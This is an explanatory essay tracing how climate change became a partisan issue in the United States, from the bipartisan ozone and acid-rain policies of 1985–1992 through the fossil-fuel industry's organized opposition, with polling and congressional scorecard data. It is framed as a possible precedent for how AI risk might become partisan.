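# How climate change became a partisan issue in the United States, and what that predicts for AI risk

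## What it means for an issue to become partisan, and how far apart the parties are on climate

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth, which almost all climate scientists attribute mostly to human activity, mainly burning coal, oil and gas. It is also one of the subjects on which Republicans and Democrats in the United States disagree most. Few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988, and for several years afterwards a person's party barely predicted how much they worried about it. AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence will cause very large harm, through loss of human control or catastrophic misuse. People concerned about it now study how climate change became partisan, because AI risk might become partisan in a similar way.

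Gallup has tracked worry about global warming since 1989 by asking people whether they personally worry about it a great deal, a fair amount, only a little or not at all. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared the answers by party and found "virtually no difference" between Democrats, independents and Republicans in 1990. In March 2026, a record-low 6% of Republicans worried a great deal, while Democrats have averaged 69% since 2017, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

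The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, surveyed 3,524 adults in the same month. Kennedy and Pula (2026) found in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little about climate change. Republicans also differ among themselves. Among Republicans under 30, 48% thought the government was doing too little, and 54% of all Republicans wanted the country to take part in international climate efforts.

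### Polarization, sorting, cues and ownership

Issue polarization happens when the parties' positions on an issue move apart, among politicians, voters or both. People can disagree bitterly about an issue for decades without the parties dividing over it. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol 2018) gives the example of Prohibition, which had many supporters ("drys") and opponents ("wets") in both parties until its repeal in 1933.

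A gap between the parties can open even if national opinion doesn't change. Suppose there are 100 voters, 50 in each party, and 50 of them worry about warming. At first, 25 Republicans and 25 Democrats worry, so each party is at 50% and the gap is zero. Later, 10 Republicans and 40 Democrats worry. That is 20% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats, a gap of 60 points, but the total is still 50 voters. This is party sorting, in which people's views come to match their party even if the spread of views in the population stays the same.

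Those numbers could have two explanations. Fifteen Republicans may have stopped worrying while 15 Democrats started. Or nobody changed their mind, and 15 worried Republicans became Democrats while 15 unworried Democrats became Republicans. A poll that draws a fresh sample each year, as Gallup's does, gives the same result either way, so it can't show on its own that individual Republicans stopped believing in climate change. Some of the people who answered as Republicans in 1990 have since left the party, and others have joined it.

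American opinion has at times come close to the invented case. In 1997, 48% of adults told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, and in 2010, 50% did. Meanwhile, the gap between the parties on the question grew from 4 points to 41. The share of adults who worried a great deal about global warming was also similar at the start and end of a longer period. In the Gallup series that Climate Advocacy Lab (2026) reproduces, it was 30% in 1990 and 28% in 2010, though it rose to 41% and fell again in between.

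Voters can learn which view goes with which party from elite cues, which are signals from politicians or other prominent figures. Few people can check a climate model, so they rely on the judgment of someone they trust, who may later change position. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) recounts that Jim Inhofe, then a Republican congressman from Oklahoma, cosponsored the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. In February 2015, as chairman of the Senate's environment committee, Inhofe brought a snowball into the chamber to mock talk of record warmth (Guber, 2017). Cues from the opposing party, called out-group cues, can also push voters away from the position they endorse.

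One pattern in the surveys fits this account well. Guber found that in 2010, Democrats who said they understood global warming worried about it more than other Democrats, while Republicans who said they understood it worried less than other Republicans. If knowledge of the science determined how much people worried, it should have moved both groups in the same direction. But the psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues, who polled before and after the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement, found the strongest sorting by party among people who knew little about the subject.

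Issue ownership is voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. It can exist without polarization. For example, voters in both parties may want clean rivers and agree that Democrats are more likely to deliver them.

### Measuring the gap among voters

Gallup asks people when the effects of global warming will begin, with answers ranging from "they have already begun" to never. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) breaks down the answers by party up to 2016, and Gallup's 2026 survey extends the series.

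| Said the effects had already begun | Republicans | Democrats | Gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 | 48% |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 12 | 54% |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 | 61% |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 | 50% |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 | 59% |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 | 61% |

*Climate-Change Views*, an earlier Gallup article by Dunlap, gives 47% for Republicans and 46% for Democrats in 1997, an even smaller starting gap. Democrats have moved further than Republicans on this question since then, rising 30 points while Republicans fell 20, although people usually describe the split as Republicans turning away. Much of the Republican fall had happened by 2010.

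The size of the gap depends partly on the question. In 2026 Gallup asked whether rising temperatures over the last century were due more to pollution from human activities or to natural changes, and 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans chose human activities, a gap of 62 points. Pew also let people answer that there was no solid evidence of warming or that they were not sure, and it counted independents who lean toward a party with that party. In its poll, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans chose human activities, a gap of 54 points. Both gaps are large, but they differ by eight points even though the surveys were taken in the same month, so small changes may not mean much.

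Measuring the party gap from 1990 makes the later change look as large as possible, because 1990 was a low point between two periods of disagreement. The parties always differed less on how worried they were than on what government should do. Dunlap notes that from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, Democrats were typically about 10 points more likely than Republicans to want more spending on the environment. *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, a post by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, tracks the same subject in the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll in which the gap narrowed during the 1980s, closed by the end of the decade and then reopened. Many people also did not yet know enough about global warming to disagree over it. In 1992, 22% told Gallup they did not understand it at all.

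Even so, the gap has grown considerably since then. Guber combined respondents' worry about six environmental problems, including global warming, into a scale from 0 to 18. With age, education, income, race and sex held constant, a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, 2.1 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010.

### Measuring the gap among politicians

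The usual measure for members of Congress is the scorecard of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that has rated them since 1970. The League selects a set of votes and scores each member by the percentage they cast on the side it favours. In 1970 Senate Republicans averaged 29 and Senate Democrats 44, according to IFLScience's *Republican Senators Vote Against the Environment and Public Health*. Party was a poor predictor of individual members' scores. Dykstra (2021) notes in *Keeping score on the environment* that in 1980 Newt Gingrich, the Georgia Republican who later became Speaker of the House, scored 50, while the Tennessee Democrat Al Gore scored 35.

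The parties' averages moved apart slowly at first. The 1990 figures come from the League of Conservation Voters' *LCV Scorecard 1990*, the 1999–2000 figures from the magazine Grist, and the 2016 figures from the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*.

| Average score | House Republicans | House Democrats | Senate Republicans | Senate Democrats |
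|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | – | – | 29 | 44 |
| 1980 | 37 | 54 | – | – |
| 1990 | 40 | 68 | 32 | 65 |
| 1999–2000 | 17 | 77 | 12 | 79 |
| 2016 | 5 | 94 | 14 | 96 |

Senate Republicans reached an average of 1 in 2017, the lowest on record, as Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans* reported.

These scores cover the environment in general, and an advocacy group chooses which votes count. The eight House votes of 1990 dealt with matters such as warranties on car pollution controls, organic food labels and a Nebraska river; none concerned greenhouse gases. The League of Conservation Voters' *2025 Scorecard Report* explains that the group leaves out consensus measures except in rare circumstances, which tilts the score toward divisive votes. The 2025 list also includes votes on a voting-rights bill and presidential nominees. A Republican with a score near zero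 has therefore not necessarily opposed every environmental measure that came up.

Still, it is fairly clear that politicians divided by party before voters did. In 1990, when Republican and Democratic voters were about equally worried, the parties' average scores in the House were already 28 points apart. In the Congress elected in 1994, which Republicans controlled, House Republicans averaged 15 and House Democrats 76, according to the environmental writer Donella Meadows. Some of the drop in Republican scores may have come from the new majority's power to decide which bills reached a vote. In 1997, Republican and Democratic voters were still almost equally likely to say that warming had begun.

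That order is consistent with the idea that voters followed their leaders. Abortion is a precedent. Karol notes that Republican voters were slightly more pro-choice than Democratic voters until the mid-1980s, well after Ronald Reagan and other Republican leaders had come out against abortion. But Dunlap and colleagues point out that political scientists still disagree about how much leaders sway voters and how much activists and primary voters push politicians toward the extremes.

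Geography can explain only part of the split between the parties. Southerners rose from 16% of congressional Republicans in 1971–1972 to 45% in 2015–2016, while the Democrats' southern share halved. Karol tested whether this shift explained the split by looking at states that had one senator from each party. Although both senators represented the same electorate, their scores moved apart about as much as scores in the Senate as a whole.

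### Other issues and other countries

American parties have moved apart on many issues, and further on climate than on the rest. Guber compared how much Democrats and Republicans worried about nearly a dozen national problems in 2010, including health care, terrorism and unemployment. The quality of the environment divided them most, with illegal immigration close behind, and global warming divided them even more. In a 2023 Pew survey on what the president and Congress should treat as a top priority, the partisan gaps were 47 points on protecting the environment and 46 on dealing with climate change, about ten points wider than the gap on the next issue, according to AI Impacts.

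The gap between left and right on climate varies by country and depends on the question asked. Heninger's post draws on a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies that asked people whether they would change how they live and work to reduce the effects of climate change. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other country's. Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had no significant gap.

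Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan's *Long-Run Trends in Partisan Polarization of Climate Policy-Relevant Attitudes Across Countries* used surveys from 36 countries between 1993 and 2020. For each country and year, it calculated how much of the variation in people's answers could be predicted from the party they supported. This share rises when the parties' averages move apart or when supporters of the same party come to agree more with one another. It rose substantially in the United States, other English-speaking countries and much of Western Europe, but not elsewhere.

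The other English-speaking countries come closest to the American pattern, because supporters of their mainstream parties have also split over how dangerous climate change is. In Western Europe the sharper split is over paying for environmental protection through higher prices, higher taxes or a lower standard of living, and it is mainly between supporters of green parties and supporters of right-wing populist parties. These findings are hard to reconcile with a list that counts Britain, France and Spain as undivided. The difference is probably because comparing the left and right on willingness to change their own habits misses disagreements between individual parties. Japan and South Korea are safer examples of countries where climate has not become a partisan issue.

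The comparison shows that climate change does not inevitably split democracies into two camps. It also suggests that general partisan hostility is not enough to cause this split. France and South Korea are about as partisan overall as the United States, and across the 14 countries where Heninger could compare overall partisanship with partisanship on climate, the two were not correlated, though 14 is a small sample. Caldwell and colleagues found that a wider spread of opinion in a society did not explain the trend either. Instead, existing disagreements had become more closely tied to party through sorting. Free-market ideology is only a slightly better explanation, since party divisions on climate mostly grew more than divisions between the economic left and right. Causes specific to the United States can't explain everything either, unless they spread to the other English-speaking countries.

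### Proposed causes

Dunlap and colleagues stress a countermovement (organized opposition to a social movement) in which fossil-fuel companies, conservative foundations and think tanks worked to cast doubt on the science. Dunlap also points to conservative commentators such as the radio host Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the evidence and the proposed emission cuts in the 1990s. Psychologists have proposed solution aversion, in which people who dislike a remedy, such as a tax or a regulation, come to doubt the problem it is meant to solve. Guber suggests that Al Gore's campaigning drew attention to the danger but also emboldened his opponents. Karol looks to changes in the party coalitions, as environmental groups joined the Democrats and energy and farming interests moved their money to the Republicans.

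Some accounts of the partisan split focus on religion and the fight among evangelical leaders over "creation care", the idea that Christians have a duty to God to protect the environment. Others focus on the defeat of cap and trade, a legal limit on total emissions divided into permits that companies can buy and sell, and on the Tea Party activists who turned against it in 2009. Critics of the Green New Deal blame bundling, or combining policies on several subjects in one proposal, such as climate targets and a job guarantee. A broader explanation is that party has become a social identity, so people adopt their side's view on one subject after another. Heninger gives most weight to the choices of individual decision makers, who could have chosen differently.

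## 1985–1992: acid rain, the ozone layer and the first climate policies

In 1988 the Senate voted unanimously to approve a treaty to protect the ozone layer. In October 1990 the House voted 401 to 25 for a law to cut acid rain, even though the parties' overall voting records on the environment had already moved well apart. Climate change entered national politics in the same few years, and for a while it looked as if it might also win support from both parties.

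### Hansen's testimony and Bush's promise

A few members of Congress were concerned about carbon dioxide before most of the public had heard of the problem. In June 1986, eight senators, three of them Republicans, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences that they were "deeply disturbed" by the research, according to *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (Hecht and Tirpak, 1995). Alan Hecht and Dennis Tirpak followed the negotiations as officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

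Most Americans learned of global warming through James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. He testified to the Senate energy committee on June 23, 1988, during the Midwest's worst drought in 50 years. The transcript, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988), contains three claims. First, the world was about 0.4°C warmer than its 1950–1980 average. Warming that large had about a 1% probability of happening by chance, so Hansen was 99% confident that the trend was real. Second, he had "a high degree of confidence" that greenhouse gases were the cause. Third, his climate model suggested that hot summers in Washington would increase from one year in three to 55% to 70% of years by the 1990s. Hansen added that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect.

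People soon merged the first two claims. Hecht and Tirpak, for example, wrote that Hansen was 99% certain greenhouse gases had caused the warming. Many climate scientists thought the evidence was not yet that strong, and a few rebuked Hansen publicly, as Heninger recounts in AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*. But the testimony made headlines around the world, and within weeks members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, according to Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress*.

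George H. W. Bush, then vice president and the Republican candidate for president, took up the issue that summer. Speaking on the shore of Lake Erie in Michigan, he promised to hold a global conference on the environment at the White House in his first year, with warming on the agenda. He also said he would answer the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect" (Waldman and Hulac 2018, *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy*). The Democratic candidate, Michael Dukakis, ridiculed this as an "election-year conversion" (Deseret News, *Bush takes to environmental road*). Dukakis was accusing Bush of arriving late to a popular cause, a very different attack from those candidates would make on climate twenty years later.

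### The Reagan administration and the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, was created the same year. The Reagan administration proposed it largely because the administration's own members disagreed, though writers often cite its role as evidence that Republicans once led on climate.

In 1985 scientists meeting at Villach, Austria, concluded that warming could arrive sooner than expected, because other gases were adding to the effect of carbon dioxide. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, then wrote to Secretary of State George Shultz urging the United States to act. According to Hecht and Tirpak, federal agencies argued over the reply. Most opposed a climate treaty, and the Department of Energy objected that government officials had not written the Villach report. The EPA and the State Department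 favoured a treaty and suggested that governments run their own scientific assessment, which the other agencies could accept. Some officials saw this as a way to "buy time", while others hoped it would build agreement, as an earlier assessment of the ozone layer had.

Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist who was campaigning for emission cuts at the time, recalls on an Environmental Defense Fund blog that the government also wanted to keep activist scientists from controlling the agenda. The historian Spencer Weart similarly writes in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* that the administration feared more strong statements from independent scientists and preferred a panel whose members were appointed by governments. If the aim was delay, it failed, because the IPCC's first report found in 1990 that emissions were likely to cause substantial warming, and treaty negotiations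 began within months.

### The dispute inside the Bush White House

Bush's State Department began 1989 ready to act on climate change. "We simply cannot wait – the costs of inaction will be too high," officials wrote in a February briefing paper that Wampler (2015) published in *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s*, a collection of declassified documents. Secretary of State James Baker told an IPCC meeting that month that the world probably couldn't wait for every uncertainty to be resolved. It was his only speech on the subject, and he then withdrew from climate policy because of a possible conflict of interest.

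Three other officials came to dominate it: John Sununu, the White House chief of staff; Richard Darman, the budget director; and Michael Boskin, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers. According to Hecht and Tirpak, they doubted that the science justified the expense, feared an open-ended bill for aid to poor countries, and distrusted the motives of the European governments that wanted binding limits. Cost estimates varied enough to leave room for doubt. In 1990 Boskin's council put the cost of switching to cleaner energy at between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100. A year later Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that the country could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 30% within 25 years at minimal cost.

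Sununu, who had trained as an engineer, ran his own simple climate models and told people that the scientists were wrong. In 1989 Hansen complained that Darman's budget office had softened his written testimony to a committee chaired by Al Gore. That November, at a meeting of environment ministers in the Netherlands, the United States joined Japan and the Soviet Union in blocking a declaration with specific emission goals. Bush hosted a White House conference on climate in the spring of 1990, later than he had promised, but it dealt with science and economics rather than emission cuts.

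Wampler attributes the administration's retreat to growing opposition from business. Hecht and Tirpak give more weight to the economic forecasts and to the three officials' general dislike of regulation. These explanations are compatible, and in both the decisive argument was among Republicans.

### The UN climate convention

European governments wanted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change to set "targets and timetables", meaning fixed limits on emissions by fixed dates. The United States refused throughout the negotiations, so British negotiators drafted a compromise in which industrialized countries would report on their policies "with the aim of" returning emissions to 1990 levels. Clayton Yeutter, a White House counselor, assured Congress in writing that the word "aim" did not commit the country to anything. Bush signed the convention in Rio de Janeiro on June 12, 1992, one of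 154 national leaders to do so.

The Senate approved the convention on October 7 by a division vote, in which senators stand to be counted but their names aren't recorded. Heninger correctly infers that the treaty had support in both parties, since it needed two-thirds of the votes and the Senate would have called the roll if the outcome had been in doubt. But the nine senators who put statements on the record supported it for opposite reasons (U.S. Senate, *Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 1992). All four Republicans praised it for containing no binding limits, while all five Democrats regretted their absence and called it a first step at best.

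Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, a coal state, voted for the treaty even though he said there was "no conclusive evidence of significant long-term global warming". He first got an assurance that no president could reinterpret the treaty as binding without going back to the Senate. Gore called it "nonbinding and very weak". Joe Biden said the White House effect had been powerful, but in the opposite direction from the one Bush had promised.

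The division wasn't strictly by party. The New York Republican Sherwood Boehlert joined two Democrats in sponsoring a House bill to hold carbon dioxide at 1990 levels by 2000, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1992 Scorecard Vote*. But in June 1992 the Oil & Gas Journal's *Door Still Open for Action on Issue of Global Warming* reported that the current Congress seemed unlikely to limit or tax fossil fuels. Even the Global Climate Coalition, the main industry group opposing emission limits, endorsed ratifying the UN climate treaty, according to Climate Files' *1992 GCC UN Framework Convention on Climate Change Statement*. Agreement was easy because the treaty required almost nothing of anyone. But both parties also voted for the ozone treaty and the acid rain law, which did impose real limits.

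### The Montreal Protocol

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans, were destroying this ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

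The Reagan administration split over ozone much as the Bush administration later did over climate. The State Department and the EPA wanted a treaty with deep cuts. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, the budget office and others questioned the science and worried about the cost to industry. In the memos that Wampler collected, the State Department's lawyers expected that without a treaty, the courts would force the EPA to restrict CFCs in the United States alone, putting American companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones. A treaty would bind their competitors too. Reagan overruled the objectors in the summer of 1987. Shultz, who met him twice about it, later described the treaty as an insurance policy that even people who doubted the science could accept.

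Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. The Senate approved the treaty 83–0 on March 14, 1988, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*. The EPA estimated that it would cost the United States $20 billion to $30 billion over many decades and bring trillions of dollars in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

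Only five companies made CFCs in the United States. The largest, DuPont, made about half of the American supply and a quarter of the world's, yet CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. DuPont had fought regulation since the 1970s. It had also looked for substitutes, but set the work aside around 1980 because they cost more than CFCs and nobody would buy them without regulation. But in 1986 the company backed international limits. It said substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and a treaty would create that market.

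DuPont wanted to keep selling CFCs in the meantime. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, three senators asked the company in February 1988 to stop making them, and its chairman refused in March. Later that month, a scientific panel reported that ozone had declined by 1.7% to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere, where most of DuPont's customers lived. Three weeks after the refusal, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether. The Senate had voted by then, so the phase-out can't explain why the vote was unanimous, though DuPont's acceptance of limits in 1986 probably helped.

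Governments later tightened the treaty, and industrialized countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. When poorer countries asked for help paying for substitutes, Darman and Sununu opposed a fund to provide it. Bush approved the fund after the head of the EPA and the chief executives of major companies appealed to him directly. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty covers. The treaty's scientists expect the ozone layer to recover almost completely by the middle of this century, according to *Montreal protocol 1987*, a reposted State Department text.

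### Acid rain and the trading of permits

When a power plant burns coal, the sulfur in it becomes sulfur dioxide, which can drift hundreds of miles before it falls as acid rain. In the 1980s the largest emitters were in and around the Ohio Valley, while much of the damage to lakes and forests was in the Northeast and Canada.

Industry successfully opposed controls for a decade, with utilities and the miners' union lobbying on the same side. The Reagan administration called for more research. In Congress, where members came from was a better guide to their position than their party. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who led the Senate's Democrats, kept acid rain bills from reaching a vote to protect miners of high-sulfur coal. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, held back clean air bills in the House to protect the car industry. New England Republicans such as John Chafee and Robert Stafford pushed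 for emissions cuts.

Cost-sharing was another obstacle. A 1983 House bill would have put scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, on the 50 dirtiest plants and paid for most of the work with a nationwide charge on electricity. Western states that burned cleaner coal saw no reason to pay for scrubbers in Ohio.

Two changes at the start of 1989 broke the deadlock. Bush, who had promised action on acid rain, replaced Reagan, and George Mitchell of Maine replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader. That June, Bush proposed cutting annual sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons, or about 40%, from their 1980 level. His plan used cap and trade, which economists and the Environmental Defense Fund had promoted. Each tradable permit covers one ton, and every plant must hand over enough permits at the end of each year to match its emissions.

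Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons a year, and the government wants their combined emissions to fall from 20,000 tons to 12,000. Plant A can switch to cleaner coal and cut emissions for $200 a ton. Plant B would need new equipment, which would cost $600 a ton. If the law requires each plant to cut 4,000 tons, A spends $0.8 million and B spends $2.4 million, for a total of $3.2 million.

Now suppose that each plant gets 6,000 free permits and can trade them. A cuts its emissions by 8,000 tons, to 2,000, at a cost of $1.6 million. It sells its 4,000 spare permits to B for $400 each, which exactly covers that cost. B makes no cuts and pays $1.6 million for permits instead of $2.4 million for equipment. Total emissions are still 12,000 tons, but the two plants together have spent half as much on reducing them. The drawback is that people who live near B get no cleaner air.

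Trading also made the regional dispute easier to settle, because the way Congress divided the free permits among plants didn't affect the total reduction. In the example, if Congress gave 1,000 of A's permits to B, $400,000 would move from A to B, but total emissions would stay at 12,000 tons. Members could therefore bargain over money without weakening the environmental goal.

The acid rain program in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments covered 110 large, mostly coal-fired plants from 1995 and nearly all sizable fossil-fuel plants from 2000. Plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio received 200,000 extra permits a year in the first phase. Utilities that installed scrubbers, which let them keep using high-sulfur coal, qualified for permits from a separate reserve. Senator Robert Byrd proposed payments for miners who lost their jobs, but the Senate rejected his amendment 49–50. The final law included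 a smaller program of retraining and benefits. The Senate passed the bill 89–10 the day after the House, and Bush signed it in November 1990.

Power plants emitted 15.7 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990, 11.2 million in 2000 and about 5 million in 2010. Before the law passed, the government forecast that it would cost several billion dollars a year, but later studies found that it cost between $1 billion and $2 billion. Trading was only partly responsible for these results. Railroad deregulation had made low-sulfur coal from Wyoming cheap to ship east, and much of the decline in emissions after 2004 came from newer pollution rules and the equipment that utilities installed to meet them.

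### Comparing the three problems

| | Ozone | Acid rain | Climate, around 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polluters | Five US producers, thousands of business users | 110 power plants, later most fossil-fuel plants | Power plants, factories and millions of vehicles and buildings |
| Cost | $20–30 billion over many decades | Forecast at several billion dollars a year; actually $1–2 billion | Estimates from almost nothing to $3.6 trillion by 2100 |
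| Substitutes | About five years away in 1986 | Low-sulfur coal and scrubbers already on sale | Efficiency, gas and nuclear power; no cheap way to filter out carbon dioxide |
| Visibility of harm | Maps of the ozone hole; skin cancer was a familiar disease | Lakes without fish | Warming still smaller than normal local swings in temperature |
| Timing of harm | Ozone loss under way, most cancers decades off | Already under way | Mostly decades off |
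| Who gained from regulation | Makers of substitutes; people everywhere | The Northeast and Canada; western coal mines; scrubber makers | Future generations; gas, nuclear and efficiency companies |

In the 1992 debate Trent Lott, a Mississippi Republican, argued that a cap could work for sulfur dioxide but not for carbon dioxide, which came from "millions of homes, automobiles, trucks, and small businesses". Lott overstated the practical difficulty, because a government can regulate the few thousand companies that mine, refine, import or pipe fossil fuels. But those companies would pass the cost on to nearly every household. Lott also cited a forecast that a carbon tax high enough to hold emissions at their 1988 level would eliminate 560,000 jobs.

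Carbon dioxide was also harder to deal with because the United States couldn't solve the problem alone. An American law was enough to cut most of the acid rain that fell on New England, and a small group of countries produced most CFCs. But on greenhouse gases, Larry Craig, an Idaho Republican, quoted Gore's own warning that even if every industrial country halved its emissions, growth in developing countries would push the world total far higher by 2030. Craig concluded that American workers would bear the cost for a benefit nobody could measure.

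The harm from ozone loss was less immediate than people tend to remember. Most of the cancers the treaty prevented would have occurred decades later, and nobody could see or feel the ozone layer thinning. Legislators can evidently vote unanimously to prevent distant, invisible harm when the remedy is cheap.

### Which differences can explain the later split

Jerry Taylor, a former climate skeptic who later tried to persuade conservatives to act, told Waldman and Hulac that climate "could have gone either way", and that Republicans might have come to accept it as they had accepted acid rain. The history of acid rain partly supports Taylor. Opponents of acid rain controls were rich, well organized and able to block legislation for ten years, but the issue didn't become partisan. So powerful industrial opposition is not enough to divide the parties. It also matters whether the opponents are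 concentrated in one party, and in the 1980s the defenders of high-sulfur coal included some of the most senior Democrats in Congress.

Acid rain is also weaker evidence than Taylor's comparison suggests. Bush was willing to spend a few billion dollars a year to reduce it. His advisers expected serious limits on carbon dioxide to cost far more, and Congress had no obvious way to compensate everyone who would pay. A president more committed than Bush might have won a modest climate law in 1990, but would have found it harder to keep Republican support as the limits tightened.

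Nearly every difference in the table already existed while climate was a bipartisan issue. Carbon dioxide came from just as many sources in 1990, when Republican and Democratic voters were equally worried about warming, as in 2010, when their views differed widely. Substitutes for fossil fuels got cheaper over that period, which should have made agreement easier. Japan and South Korea faced the same physical problem, but their parties didn't divide over it as America's did. So the nature of the problem can't by itself explain when the split came or why it was so wide in the United States.

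Binding limits on carbon dioxide were likely to start a bigger fight than limits on CFCs or sulfur. As of 1992, Congress had not yet had to vote on such limits, so the disagreement in the senators' statements had no consequences for either side. The cap-and-trade bills of 2003 to 2010 borrowed the acid rain program's method, but that was not enough to win Republican votes.

A more recent vote suggests that the differences still matter. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs, don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In September 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that phases them down (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *US ratifies global phase out of HFCs*). Democrats and their allies held 50 seats, so at least 19 Republicans voted for a climate measure when the parties were deeply divided over climate. Only a handful of companies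 made the chemicals, and American manufacturers had replacements to sell and lobbied for the amendment. It also helped that hardly any voters had heard of the amendment.

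## 1989 onward: how fossil-fuel companies and conservative foundations organized opposition

In June 1989, a year after James Hansen's testimony, the National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition to fight mandatory limits on carbon emissions. The industries that joined thought Hansen had been alarmist, and they had just watched governments restrict CFCs through the Montreal Protocol. Conservative think tanks soon began their own campaign. Sociologists call the two campaigns together the climate countermovement.

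In rough outline, companies paid dues to coalitions, which lobbied Congress and commissioned studies of what emission cuts would cost. Foundations and some companies funded think tanks. The think tanks published attacks on climate science and policy, and they gave titles and platforms to a few scientists who shared their doubts. Those scientists testified to Congress and gave reporters a dissenting view to quote. Researchers have documented these activities fairly well, but it is much harder to show whether they changed what voters believed.

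### The Global Climate Coalition

In *Advocating inaction* (2022), the sociologist Robert Brulle pieced together the coalition's history from tax filings, testimony, archives and interviews. The coalition grew from 16 organizations to 79 in two years. Oil companies were never the largest group. On average, electric utilities made up about 22% of the members, as did coal, steel and rail companies together, compared with 15% for oil and gas. But the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, belonged from the start and represented all the major oil companies.

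The coalition's first witness before Congress, in July 1989, came from DuPont, which had accepted international limits on CFCs only three years earlier. By 1990 the coalition had settled on three arguments: the science was uncertain, emission cuts would hurt the economy, and developing countries had to make cuts too. It commissioned economists to support the second argument. In their first report, they estimated that cutting emissions 20% by 2000 would raise the cost of power by 20% for industry and 15% for households. Paul Bernstein, who wrote several of the later studies, has since said that the economists deliberately didn't examine the full cost of failing to act.

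In 1993 the coalition hired the public relations firm of E. Bruce Harrison, who had developed the chemical industry's attack on *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. The firm looked for outside experts who would repeat the coalition's arguments, and it planned to recruit business leaders in particular congressional districts. That October the Clinton administration published a climate plan that relied entirely on voluntary measures. The coalition told its parent organization that it had played "a pivotal role", although lobbyists have an incentive to claim credit when reporting to their funders.

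The argument from uncertainty became harder to defend in December 1995, when the IPCC concluded that humans had a "discernible" influence on the climate. According to Brulle, the coalition's scientific advisers told it in a memo that month that nearly all the skeptics' arguments were wrong. The coalition kept using them and joined a campaign against Ben Santer, the lead author of the IPCC chapter behind the conclusion. Critics accused him of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons. Frederick Seitz, a physicist at the Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that he had "never witnessed a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". The IPCC's chairman explained the edits and defended Santer, and in July 1996 the countries in the UN climate convention endorsed the report. One IPCC official told Brulle that the attack had been "totally ineffective".

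The coalition had more success in the Senate. It helped the Democrat Robert Byrd and the Republican Chuck Hagel gather support for a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. The resolution passed 95–0 in July 1997. Byrd had also delayed acid rain controls for years. In both cases, an industry lobby with allies in both parties blocked a policy without dividing the parties over it.

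BP was the first major company to leave the coalition, in 1996 or 1997 (accounts differ), and Shell, Ford, General Motors and Texaco followed by 2000. After President George W. Bush withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, officials preparing to meet the coalition's representatives in June 2001 wrote in their talking points that "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you". That was partly a courtesy, since most senators had opposed the treaty for years. The coalition disbanded in January 2002.

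All this cost surprisingly little. The coalition recorded $8.3 million in spending between 1994 and 2001. In 1997, it and other trade associations spent another $13 million on one advertising campaign against Kyoto.

### The petroleum institute's plan and Exxon's forecasts

In April 1998 the New York Times reported on a leaked plan for a campaign about climate science. Staff of the American Petroleum Institute, Exxon, Chevron and the electric utility Southern Company had drafted it with several conservative groups, including the Marshall Institute. They proposed to recruit scientists and train them to talk to the press. They defined victory as the point at which average citizens and the news media recognized the uncertainties in climate science. The plan was a draft, and it isn't clear how much of it anyone carried out. But it shows that some companies and think tanks worked together and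 wanted to influence the public as well as Congress.

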